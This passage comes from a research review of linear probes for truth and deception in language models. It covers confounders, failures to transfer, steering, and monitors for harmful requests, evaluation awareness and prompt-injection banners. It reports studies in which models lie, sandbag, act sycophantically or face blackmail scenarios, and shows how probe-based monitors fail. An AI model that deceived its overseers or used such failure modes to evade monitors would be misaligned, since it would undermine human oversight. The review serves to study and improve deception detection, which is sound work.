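The last figure is inflated because they picked each best probe after seeing its test score. But the differences between probes reflect more than noise. When they picked the best probe on half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also generated a test set for each of the 16 types of deception. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 types, compared with about 3 by chance, and beat the generic probe for 12.

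These results support some specialization, but they don't show that each type has its own internal state. Probes for six of the types, including evasion, forgery and white lies, gave highly correlated scores, and Natarajan and colleagues accept that part of what the probes detect may be a shared signal of deceptive intent. Probes trained on the target datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so choosing the best type for each dataset closed only about a third of the gap between the generic probe and the target-trained ones. The rest of the gap must have other causes, which may include confounders within each dataset that only a target-trained probe can exploit.

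### Properties that coincide with truth

The more sceptical version of the view, that the label may not name an internal state, owes much to the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), they rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's truth probes, which were small nonlinear networks, for Meta's 30-billion-parameter LLaMA. They trained the probes on several topics and tested them on another, first with ordinary statements and then with negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges below cover three layers.

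| Accuracy on | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated statements | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated statements, after adding negations from the other topic to the training data | 53–60% | 57–63% |

For the last row, the training data also included the unnegated form of every test statement. Accuracy below 50% suggests that the probes largely ignored the word "not" and responded to how closely the rest of the sentence resembled a true one.

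They also tested contrast-consistent search, a method from Burns and colleagues that needs no truth labels. It gives a statement the probability p⁺ and its negation p⁻, and trains the probe to minimize

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the loss favours probabilities for a statement and its negation that add up to 1. The second penalizes a probe that gives 0.5 to both. The probes achieved a low loss, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%. Some of the nonlinear ones had learned to detect negation. At the last layer, they gave ordinary statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although about half of each were true. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann's shorter account, reports that linear probes did no better, with accuracies of 53% to 56%. A note in the journal version, *Still no lie detector for language models*, adds that the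 linear probes could not detect negation but found other directions unrelated to truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that better training data can't fully solve the problem, although these failures alone could just mean that the probes needed better data. Researchers can only train on statements that they can label with confidence, which tend to have other things in common. A probe might pick out statements that are true and easy to verify online, or those that most Westerners believe, and still get nearly every label right. Adding true statements that few people believe would rule out some of these alternatives. But to rule out "true and verifiable", researchers would need labelled examples of truths that nobody can verify. Checking for consistency between a statement and its negation doesn't help much either, because for any property P, the probability that a statement is true and has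 P and the probability that it is false or lacks P also add up to 1.

This shows that the labels leave several candidates open, but not that the model lacks a representation of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann think that tracking truth may well help a model predict text, and they treat whether models have beliefs as an empirical question. In the journal version, they allow that if a model represents truth especially clearly, a probe might find that representation despite the other candidates.

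Even an accurate probe might not read beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster makes accurate predictions by reversing the uncle's advice, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt Jacqueline Harding's three conditions for an internal pattern to represent something: the pattern carries information about that thing, the model uses the pattern, and the pattern can be wrong. The last condition makes accuracy an awkward measure, since a probe for beliefs should give the wrong answer wherever the model is mistaken.

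*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across domains, and use by the model. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. On this account, if a model had a separate truth direction for each task, those directions would fall short on uniformity, and calling them beliefs would be less useful, though not simply wrong.

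### Why deception is hard to label

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind raise a related problem with labelling examples of deception. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to make someone else believe something false in order to bring about some outcome. Labelling an example as deceptive therefore requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. They argue that existing test sets rarely establish either.

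A conditioned response can look like a strategy. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice probably isn't trying to influence what Alice believes either. To tell the difference, researchers need to vary what the owner or user knows and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

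Role-play also makes it unclear whether a model is being deceptive. In MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, one prompt casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its posture and steady gaze, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. If the model takes the exchange for fiction, it may not be trying to deceive anyone. Natarajan and colleagues found a related problem in a scenario where the model speaks for Boeing. Their generic probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, perhaps because the role called for a lie.

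A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it hard to make Gemini drop this identity. By contrast, a request to stop role-playing almost always worked with MASK's characters. Smith and colleagues suggest that the Qwen prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was sincere.

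Researchers can avoid some of these problems by probing for lying instead of deception, where lying means that a model asserts what it believes to be false. But they still need to know what the model believes, and they will miss deception that doesn't involve lying. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false.

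### What a deception probe needs to find

Even with perfect labels, a probe can generalize only if something consistent happens inside the model whenever it deceives. Smith and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. In the easiest case, the model has a feature that is always active when it deceives. At the other extreme, a model could be a giant table of stored replies, some of them deceptive, with no internal property that distinguishes the deceptive ones. A chess program that searches through possible moves is a less artificial example. It may often play a discovered attack, in which moving one piece opens a line for another, without containing anything that represents discovered attacks, because each one results from the search. Deception in a language model could likewise be a pattern in its behaviour without a common internal cause.

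Smith and colleagues consider it an open question which of these cases applies. They expect simple, conditioned forms of deception to have separate mechanisms, but say that instances of strategic deception in models of the time had something in common, because the models needed to write out their plans. If so, a probe's failure to transfer from conditioned wrong answers to strategic deception would be weak evidence about whether strategic deception has a single internal state.

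To show that "deception" does not name a single internal state, researchers would need varied examples that are clearly strategic deception. They would then have to show that the behaviour has different internal causes in different examples, so that an intervention that stops it in one leaves it intact in others. Finding one state that drives deception in all of them would refute the claim. Smith and colleagues argue that suitable examples do not yet exist. Cooney and colleagues have since trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs they checked in the models' written reasoning. Activation probes did much worse on these models than on prompted lies. But if researchers can't be sure that two datasets both contain deception, a probe's failure to transfer between them is poor evidence that deception has no common internal state.

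## Whether a general direction exists that narrowly trained probes miss

If probes fail because their training data are too narrow, some linear direction should work across domains, and a probe trained on labelled examples from every domain should find it. If each domain has its own internal state, no such direction exists. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* argues that both views are partly right. It proposes that a model has some directions that track truth in almost every domain, others that track it in only one, and many in between, and that a probe trained on one domain learns a mixture of them.

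### A joint probe for ten datasets

The main experiments used logistic regression on Llama-3.3-70B, with activations averaged over the tokens of the model's reply. The ten datasets were

- five sets of true and false claims, covering definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethics;
- sycophantic lying, where the model answers a science question, then switches to a different answer after a user who claims expertise endorses it;
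- expectation-inverted lying, where the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement breaks the user's expectation and counts as the lie;
- three existing benchmarks where the model lies in pursuit of a goal: insider trading, sandbagging and role-playing.

For sycophancy, each lie had a matched control with the same question and user biography, but in the control the user endorsed the model's original answer. The model gave in to the user in 8.5% of cases.

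Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own dataset. Probes for the five types of truth transferred well to one another (for example, 0.99 from definitions to empirical facts) and to most of the benchmarks, but scored only about 0.55 on the two new kinds of lying. Transfer in the other direction was also poor. A sycophancy probe scored 0.60 on definitions, and the expectation-inverted probe scored about 0.28 on the five types. Yet a single linear probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each domain as the best individual probe.

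At least one direction therefore separates the classes in all ten datasets, even though probes trained on a single dataset often failed on others. But the joint probe was trained on other examples from every dataset it was tested on, so it might combine separate directions and fail on an eleventh dataset. Transfer among the five types is better evidence of something shared, because those probes were trained without labels from the target.

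The joint direction also cannot be a readout of literal truth, because true statements count as lies in the expectation-inverted data and false statements count as lies elsewhere. A weighted sum of literal truth and prompt type cannot fit both cases, because the label is an exclusive-or of the two. The activations must also hold something else, perhaps whether a statement fits what the prompt called for.

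Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, isolated this ambiguity in a game where a model should tell a secret bit to an ally and its opposite to a rival. The true bit and the answer the game calls for are identical with an ally and opposite with a rival, so labels from ally conversations alone cannot determine which of the two a probe learns. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to the rival in every test. A truth probe fitted only to ally conversations then had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival ones, while a probe fitted to both kinds scored 1.000 on the same activations.

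The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the two labels. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of it. Even so, the information was clearly still present despite the near-zero score. When the training data is narrow, the result can also depend on chance. On one prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, two probes that were both perfect on ally conversations scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival conversations.

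Post-training, which turns a base model that predicts text into a chat model, seems to widen the gap between sycophancy and other falsehoods. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* trained probes on definitions, facts, logic and fiction and tested them on sycophancy. They scored 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. In two Qwen models, the directions for sycophancy and other falsehoods moved apart only when the probes had a much stronger penalty on large weights, so the result depends partly on how the probes are fitted. The paper suggests the wider gap may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but it did not test this by intervening on the models.

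### Comparing probes by their scores

Ordinary cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether two probes will agree, because it counts every dimension equally, including those in which the data barely vary. Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this. For a source-trained probe with weights a and a target-trained probe with weights b, it is

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) √(bᵀΣb))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the target activations. The numerator is the covariance of the two probes' scores, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. The whole expression is therefore the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the target data.

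Two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8, which suggests that they nearly oppose each other. But if the two coordinates of the target activations are uncorrelated, with a variance of 1 along the first and 0.0001 along the second, the probes' Mahalanobis similarity is 0.998, because they differ only in their weight on the coordinate that hardly varies.

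In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, a linear fit on Mahalanobis similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The activations had 8,192 dimensions, but their effective dimensionality was below 100. Probe weights are also unstable. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trained each of its probes five times on overlapping data. The least similar pair of weight vectors had a median cosine similarity of 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the other, compared with 0.99 for the difference between the class means.

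Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explain why the relation is so nearly linear. Let s be the distance between the two classes' mean scores, measured in standard deviations within a class. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution, then

AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now suppose that the target-trained probe separates two equally common classes almost perfectly. Its score is then practically the label itself, so the Mahalanobis similarity is the correlation between the source-trained probe's score and the label. The class means lie at ±s/2 and the total variance is 1 + s²/4, which gives

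cos_Σ = (s/2)/√(1 + s²/4) = s/√(4 + s²)

Both quantities rise steeply at first and then level off in much the same way, so the relationship between them is nearly linear. The last column below gives values from the straight line 0.5 + cos_Σ/√π.

| Separation s | Mahalanobis similarity | AUROC | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.447 | 0.760 | 0.752 |
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.921 | 0.899 |
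| 3 | 0.832 | 0.983 | 0.969 |

Ying and colleagues found an R² of at least 0.93 in three models, at several layers and for other concepts such as gender. Ordinary cosine similarity, by contrast, was as low as 0.06. The fit is worse when the classes are unbalanced or when the reference probe is a difference of means (R² of 0.79).

The derivation also shows that the 0.98 is little evidence about truth in particular, since the relation should hold for any concept that meets the derivation's assumptions. The relation can't be used to predict transfer to unlabelled data, because computing the similarity requires a probe trained on the target data, and anyone with the labels to train one could measure the source-trained probe's AUROC directly. The result is mainly useful here as a further reason to discount the low cosine similarities that Azizian and colleagues reported between tasks.

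### Erasing one kind of truth at a time

Concept erasure removes what a linear probe can read and then checks what is left. The simplest method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a probe, takes its direction u (scaled to length 1), and replaces each activation x with

x − (u · x)u

No score along u can now distinguish any two activations. A new probe has to find another direction, and the procedure repeats.

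*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* first applied this to all the domains together. The first direction correctly classified between 85% of examples in logic and 100% in insider trading. The next four, each at right angles to the others, also worked across domains, so there are at least five general directions. The paper then removed these, along with directions shared by smaller groups of domains, and trained probes on one domain at a time. Many of these probes were accurate in their own domain but close to chance in the others.

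The paper calls these domain-specific truth directions, but a confounder found in only one dataset would produce the same pattern. A language model wrote most of the claims and their false versions, and the paper acknowledges that this may have introduced spurious features.

A second experiment used LEACE, a method that changes activations as little as possible while preventing any linear probe from predicting the chosen label. The researchers erased one type of truth, then retrained probes on all of them. Probes for the erased type fell to chance, while probes for the other types still worked on their own data but now transferred to only some of the other domains. These results fit a model with several truth directions, each shared by some of the domains. Erasing a single direction shared by all the types should have impaired every probe, and if the types had shared nothing, erasing one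 should not have affected transfer among the rest. However, the experiment tests only what probes can read, and a model may carry the same information in several places without using all of them.

### Finding the direction without target labels

A joint probe needs labels from every domain, which the designer of a monitor rarely has. Yoo and Skapars tested how well a probe performs when trained only on source data. On sandbagging, their role-playing probe scored 0.606, against 0.869 for a probe trained on the target data. They also tested the role-playing probe on two insider-trading sets. It scored 0.706 on the set where the model, acting as a trader, reports on its insider trading, and 0.874 on the set where the model is asked to confirm that it did none. Target-trained probes scored 0.936 and 0.950 on these two sets.

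They described the activations using 100 principal components, the directions along which the role-playing data vary most. A greedy search started with no components and repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC on labelled target examples. The probe's weights always came from the source data, and the target labels only determined which components it could use. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average, and the researchers tested the resulting probe on held-out target examples.

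| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Source-trained, all dimensions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Source-trained, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Source-trained, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The role-playing data therefore contain enough information to weight these components usefully once the others have been excluded. But choosing which to keep relies heavily on the target labels, since there are about 4 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 14 components from 100. The search chose different components for each target. Only five appeared in more than one set, none in all three, and the two insider-trading sets had none in common. The experiment found a good subspace for each target, but it didn't find a single subspace that worked for all of them. This doesn't rule out a general direction, because several components may be interchangeable.

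Simpler rules did not find these components. The components with the largest weights in the source-trained probe transferred no better than the full activations. Those with the largest weights in a target-trained probe worked well for insider trading reports but scored below chance on sandbagging. A component can separate the classes in opposite directions in the two datasets, and weights learned on the source then make predictions on the target worse.

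To choose components without target labels, Yoo and Skapars showed GPT-5-mini the role-playing examples that scored highest and lowest on each component. GPT-5-mini described the contrast and rated how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They kept the 19 components that received the top rating in two separate runs, including one that contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details. Using these 19 components closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary source-trained probe and the greedy one on insider trading reports, but only 25% on sandbagging. This suggests that some of the general signal can be found without target labels, though the results come from one model and one source dataset.

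Leaving a whole dataset out of training is a more direct test of generality. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* did this for probes that predict whether an answer is correct. The scores below are for Azaria and Mitchell's small nonlinear network on Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same number of examples each time. A score of 1 means the probe ranks answers as well as possible, and 0 is chance.

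| Training data | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| The target dataset | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Many other datasets | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| One dataset from a different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |

For short answers, training on varied data recovered about half of the performance lost by training on one other dataset of the same task, but for long answers it recovered none. The automatic measure of correctness accounts for part of that failure. When a language model graded the test answers instead, the probe trained on many other datasets scored 0.14 on long answers, compared with 0.33 for the probe trained on the target dataset.

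*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar benefit from joint training. Correctness probes trained on one question-answering dataset had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on others, while joint training on several datasets raised them to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

How well a probe transfers also depends on the prompt. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on arithmetic transferred better to factual questions when the prompt told the model to assess truth. They still failed on harder tasks, where the activations for true and false statements remained entangled. With one of the prompts, a probe for an arithmetic dataset reached only 0.59 on that same dataset, so better source data alone could not have solved the problem.

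The robot study, *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, found the same pattern outside language. The transferred probe was the worst of the three in 96.6% of comparisons for arm position and 92.9% for object position, and retraining on the altered scenes recovered part of the loss. But the study measured R², which falls if all predictions are off by a constant, even when the direction is right, so we can't tell from its results whether the direction or the offset was wrong.

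### Reading a direction and using it

None of these experiments shows that a model uses the direction a probe reads. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), another study of robot-control models, distinguishes decodability (whether a probe can extract a signal) from steerability (whether changing that signal changes the model's decisions).

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested steering on Llama-8B with about a thousand factual questions. The researchers added a multiple of each direction inside the network and measured the change in

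log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, making the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, making the correct answer about 7% less likely relative to the wrong one. The paper concludes that domain-specific directions steer more effectively, and that general ones may be useful for monitoring but not for control.

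The effects are small, and the general direction's effect was at least as large as the others' but had the wrong sign. The test also favoured directions learned from factual data, whereas the general direction had to cover sycophancy too. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. A fairer comparison would also measure whether the general direction reduces sycophantic answers.

Other experiments distinguish more clearly between what a probe can read and what the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B by breaking the model's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder. Of the 200 features most aligned with the probe, only 22 were among the 200 that most affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Removing 16 shared features changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16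 features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones. Almost all the changes were from "True" to "False", so the model did not become more honest.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B about invented places, for example what the capital of "Norlandia" is. A linear probe perfectly distinguished invented places from real ones. The difference-of-means direction also separated them, but adding it made the model refuse less often and fabricate more. For a choice of output format, however, one direction both detected and controlled the behaviour.

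The token position where a probe best detects a concept may also differ from the one that gives the best direction for steering. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, studied Llama-3.1-70B in scenarios that gave it a reason to deceive without telling it to. A probe could barely predict deception at the last token of the prompt (AUROC 0.604) but scored 0.981 during the reply. However, directions taken from the last prompt token worked best for steering.

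A model may use a direction even when steering along it fails. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that adding a fixed direction did not correct a model's errors on medical questions, but erasing that direction lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points. The direction seems to be entangled with computation that the model needs. Steering along a readable direction does sometimes work. Cho and colleagues changed Qwen2-7B's hallucination rate by 9.1 percentage points by steering along a correctness direction. They also found that erasing the correctness subspace reduced detection to chance, but this result shows only where the probe's information was, because it measures the probe's performance and not the model's answers.

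## What failing probes respond to instead of the concept

If a usable direction for truth exists and a narrowly trained probe misses it, the probe must be responding to something else that matched its training labels. The truth-and-cue example had one known cue, but in a real network researchers have to guess what the confounder might be. They then run a confounder test, for which they build data in which the suspected confounder and the concept imply different labels.

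A high score on ordinary test data can't replace such a test. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short proof. Let T be the concept and N the confounder, each equal to 0 or 1, and compare two scores:

s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN, where 0 < α < 1

Under s₂, every positive example scores at least 1 and every negative example scores at most α. Both scores therefore rank all positives above all negatives and have an AUROC of 1. However, only s₂ changes when N changes and T stays fixed.

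Klein then measured how much real probes' scores move when only the confounder changes. One group of probes learned to detect whether a restaurant review praises the service, using training data in which opinions of the food and the service agreed 90% of the time. Klein tested them on pairs of reviews that differed only in their opinion of the food. For Qwen2.5-7B, changing that opinion moved the service score by 54 to 83% of the distance between the two classes, among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best. The scores of probes that distinguished surgeons from nurses moved by 9 to 42% when a language model changed the gender in a biography.

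Probes relied on confounders that coincided with the concept in the training data, whether or not the two normally occur together. For example, writing in the first person is unrelated to sentiment in ordinary Amazon reviews. When Klein selected training reviews so that the two coincided, sentiment probes relied on first-person writing at least as much as on negation, which does normally accompany negative reviews. Making the confounder independent of the concept in the training data removed most of the systematic shift.

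### True and false answers under the same persona

The main tests of lie detectors come from *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote prompts for 15 personas with false beliefs: five from the real world (such as a flat-earther), five from fiction (such as a wizard from Harry Potter) and five from history (such as a medieval physician). Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 yes/no questions twice, once as the persona and once as the default assistant, for a total of 8,916 responses. The researchers kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly and the persona incorrectly. Since it is disputed what a role-playing model believes, they count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently asserts.

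On the original responses, most of the eight linear probes taken from earlier work had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 for Llama. But every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could score well by detecting which prompt was used.

The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same persona prompt, as if the model had written them there. In the "Did you lie?" method from Cooney and colleagues, the model is asked whether its previous answer was a lie, and the probe reads the activations at the model's reply. This probe's AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.328, which means it usually ranked the false answer as the more truthful one.

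Inserting an answer the model would not have given might by itself disturb a probe. As a control, the researchers placed both answers after the assistant prompt, where the false one is out of place. The same probe then scored 0.991, so inserted text alone doesn't explain the failure. The probe may have failed because a model still playing a flat-earther treats "the Earth is round" as the lie when asked.

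### Truth against likelihood, persona belief and compliance

Von Klinski and colleagues suspected that the probes were tracking things that usually accompany truth in a chat model. True answers tend to be the ones the model finds likely, for example. In the original responses for Llama, the true answer was the more likely one in 83% of pairs. The researchers built three tests that reverse such associations:

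- For likelihood, the prompt shows 16 rounds of a game that rewards false answers, most of them answered falsely. The model then finds the false answer to the next question more likely.
- For persona belief, the prompt describes a character who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to agree or disagree. The true answer contradicts the character.
- For instruction compliance, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer is "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and the false one is "[11]", which follows it. Other examples require round brackets, so the shape of the bracket does not give away the label.

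The table gives AUROCs for six of the earlier probes and a new one on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe's training data | Original responses | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-playing scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
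| "Did you lie?" after an answer | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the compliance test, all but one of the earlier probes scored below chance for truth. Jayabahu points out that when two labels are exact opposites, a probe's AUROCs for them add up to 1. So a probe that scores 0.032 for truth on this test scores 0.968 for compliance. But it may be responding to faults in general rather than to compliance specifically, because an answer in the wrong brackets is also a faulty answer.

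The exception, which scored 0.956, is no better. It scored 0.196 on the original responses, so it tends to rank false above true there. When truth and compliance always disagree, a probe that ranks compliance backwards scores very well as a truth detector. Klein warns that scoring probes only on examples where concept and confounder disagree creates the same problem.

### Adding examples in which the instructed answer is false

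The new probe builds on an existing method, logistic regression on simple true and false statements and their negations. Von Klinski and colleagues added a third kind of example, which made up a third of the training data. For instance, a system prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the user asks a question whose correct answer is "Yes". Both answers appear in the training data, labelled by whether they are true. The model assigns the false but compliant answer more than 99% of the two answers' combined probability, so in these examples the true answer is neither the compliant one nor the likely one.

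On answers given under the same persona prompt, the new probe scored 0.976, while a similar probe without the added examples scored 0.885. On compliance, the score rose from 0.105 to 1.000. An ablation showed that the improvement came from the added examples and not from chemical symbols, the extra topic they introduced, since a version that used only cities and Spanish translations scored 0.975.

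The choice of token, as well as confounders, lowered the original truth probe's score under the persona prompt. The probe scored 0.607 when it read the last token of the statement. Reading the token that marks the end of the turn instead raised the score to 0.898, before the researchers added any new examples.

The perfect scores on the three tests are weak evidence of generality, because the researchers designed the training data with these confounders in mind. The persona results are more informative, since no persona appeared in training. The new probe did worst on fictional characters, scoring 0.892 for the wizard on Llama and 0.693 on Gemma 3. Its average over all personas on Gemma 3 was 0.900, slightly below the 0.934 of the probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt.

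The researchers expect that there are more confounders than the three they tested, because the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4 scored 1.000, 1.000 and 0.990 on the three tests but 0.171 under the shared persona prompt. Something else probably caused that failure. The tests can also wrongly predict failure. On Llama, the probe trained on replies to the same prompt had the lowest compliance score, 0.032, yet scored 0.901 under the persona prompt. The model may represent following a format and staying in character as different kinds of compliance.

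### Harmful requests and their wording

Probes for malicious requests often respond to phrasing and vocabulary. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained classifiers on the last token of a request in seven open models. The classifiers were at least 98% accurate on held-out requests from the training datasets, but they detected only 0% to 43% of the requests in two other collections of harmful requests. The paper reports accuracy and not AUROC, so a misplaced threshold could account for part of this drop.

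To find out what the classifiers had learned, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of requests while keeping their grammar. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The edited requests were harmless, but the classifiers still flagged 63 to 92% of them. When GPT-4o rephrased these harmless versions, the classifiers correctly passed 83 to 100% of them. The classifiers also flagged 40 to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". Wang and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had learned instructional phrasing and trigger words.

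Two details weaken the evidence that the classifier responds to phrasing. GPT-4o was instructed to use similar-sounding replacements, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", so some edited requests may look like misspelled harmful ones. And a classifier that treats all unfamiliar wording as harmless would also label the rephrased requests as harmless. Rephrasing the harmful originals the same way would show whether the classifier still catches them.

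A simple word-counting classifier, which did not use the activations, was 84 to 100% accurate on the original datasets. This shows that wording is enough to separate them, but not that the probes relied on wording. A small nonlinear probe was no better than a linear one on the edited requests.

When asked directly whether requests were safe, the models themselves classified at least 96.5% of them correctly. They can evidently recognize harm, but they may not compute whether a request is harmful unless asked. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) gives some support for this. Adding an instruction to classify the message improved probes' AUROC on unfamiliar datasets by up to about 0.04, and it worked about as well with the meaningless labels "A" and "B" as with "malicious" and "benign".

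It is also unclear how much these surface patterns contribute to the loss on new data. David and Fomin describe earlier work by Fomin in which malicious-prompt classifiers scored 0.08 to 0.16 lower in AUROC on datasets left out of training. That work found features that identified particular datasets, but these features did not causally account for the drop. A probe can therefore respond to a confounder that explains little of its failure to generalize.

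### Probes that recognize the setting

When a label always comes with a particular setting, a probe may learn the setting instead. *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* studied a model that operates websites from screenshots. Some screenshots contained a banner with malicious instructions, and a linear probe distinguished these from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. A banner of scrambled, meaningless text could produce the same score, and the probe did not reliably separate malicious banners from scrambled ones. The paper notes that this does not prove the model ignores what a banner says. But the 0.998 is not evidence that the probe detects attacks.

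Some researchers use probes to study whether models recognize that they are being tested. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained such a probe for Llama-3.1-8B on benchmark questions and ordinary user messages of similar length. Devbunova then had another model rewrite user messages in benchmark format, for example as multiple-choice questions. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten messages as evaluations. Rewriting messages in an academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to format rather than formality.

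Devbunova also trained a probe on all four combinations of format and context, which cut the error on rewritten user messages to 7.2%. This probe correctly classified every conversational evaluation prompt, but those prompts were the opening lines of dialogues in a dialogue-reasoning dataset. They contained little to suggest a test, so the probe may have responded to features of the dataset instead. It classified none of the prompts from two safety benchmarks as evaluations, which is hard to explain if it had learned a general concept of being tested.

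A probe can also describe the current situation correctly without predicting what the model will do next. Fomin, David and LeVi (2026), in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, looked for warning signs before a harmful action in three models:

- In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a direction perfectly separated a fine-tuned model from its base version. It never crossed its threshold in 342 cases where the model went on to continue an unsafe course of action.
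- In Llama-3.1-8B, probes identified the subject area of a prompt with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for future behaviour scored 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points above always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained on one subject area showed no benefit in another in five of six cases.
- In Gemma 3 27B, directions for emotions were meaningful in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. But two versions of the scenario had indistinguishable activations until the point where their texts first differed.

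The last result is expected, because activations depend only on the text so far. If the deciding information comes later, the loss is irreducible.

The language-proficiency probes probably also learned features of their training collections, although the evidence is less direct. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* used 6,049 learner essays from nine collections in seven languages. Average agreement with the official levels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.587 on collections included in training to 0.379 on collections left out. (This is a 35% drop; the paper's figure of 37.9% appears to be a slip.) Agreement for a baseline that used only essay, sentence and word length fell from 0.446 to 0.336, so the probes' advantage over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. Agreement also fell sharply for nonlinear probes.

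Each collection has its own language, essay topics and mix of levels. About 96% of the Italian essays belong to two levels, so a probe that recognizes the collection can narrow down the level. But the paper did not vary topic or language separately, and the collections were also graded differently: one by averaged ratings, another by pairwise comparisons, and another by the course the learner attended. Transfer among the Czech, German and Italian essays, which all come from standardized tests, would come closer to isolating the effect of language.

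### What a confounder test can prove

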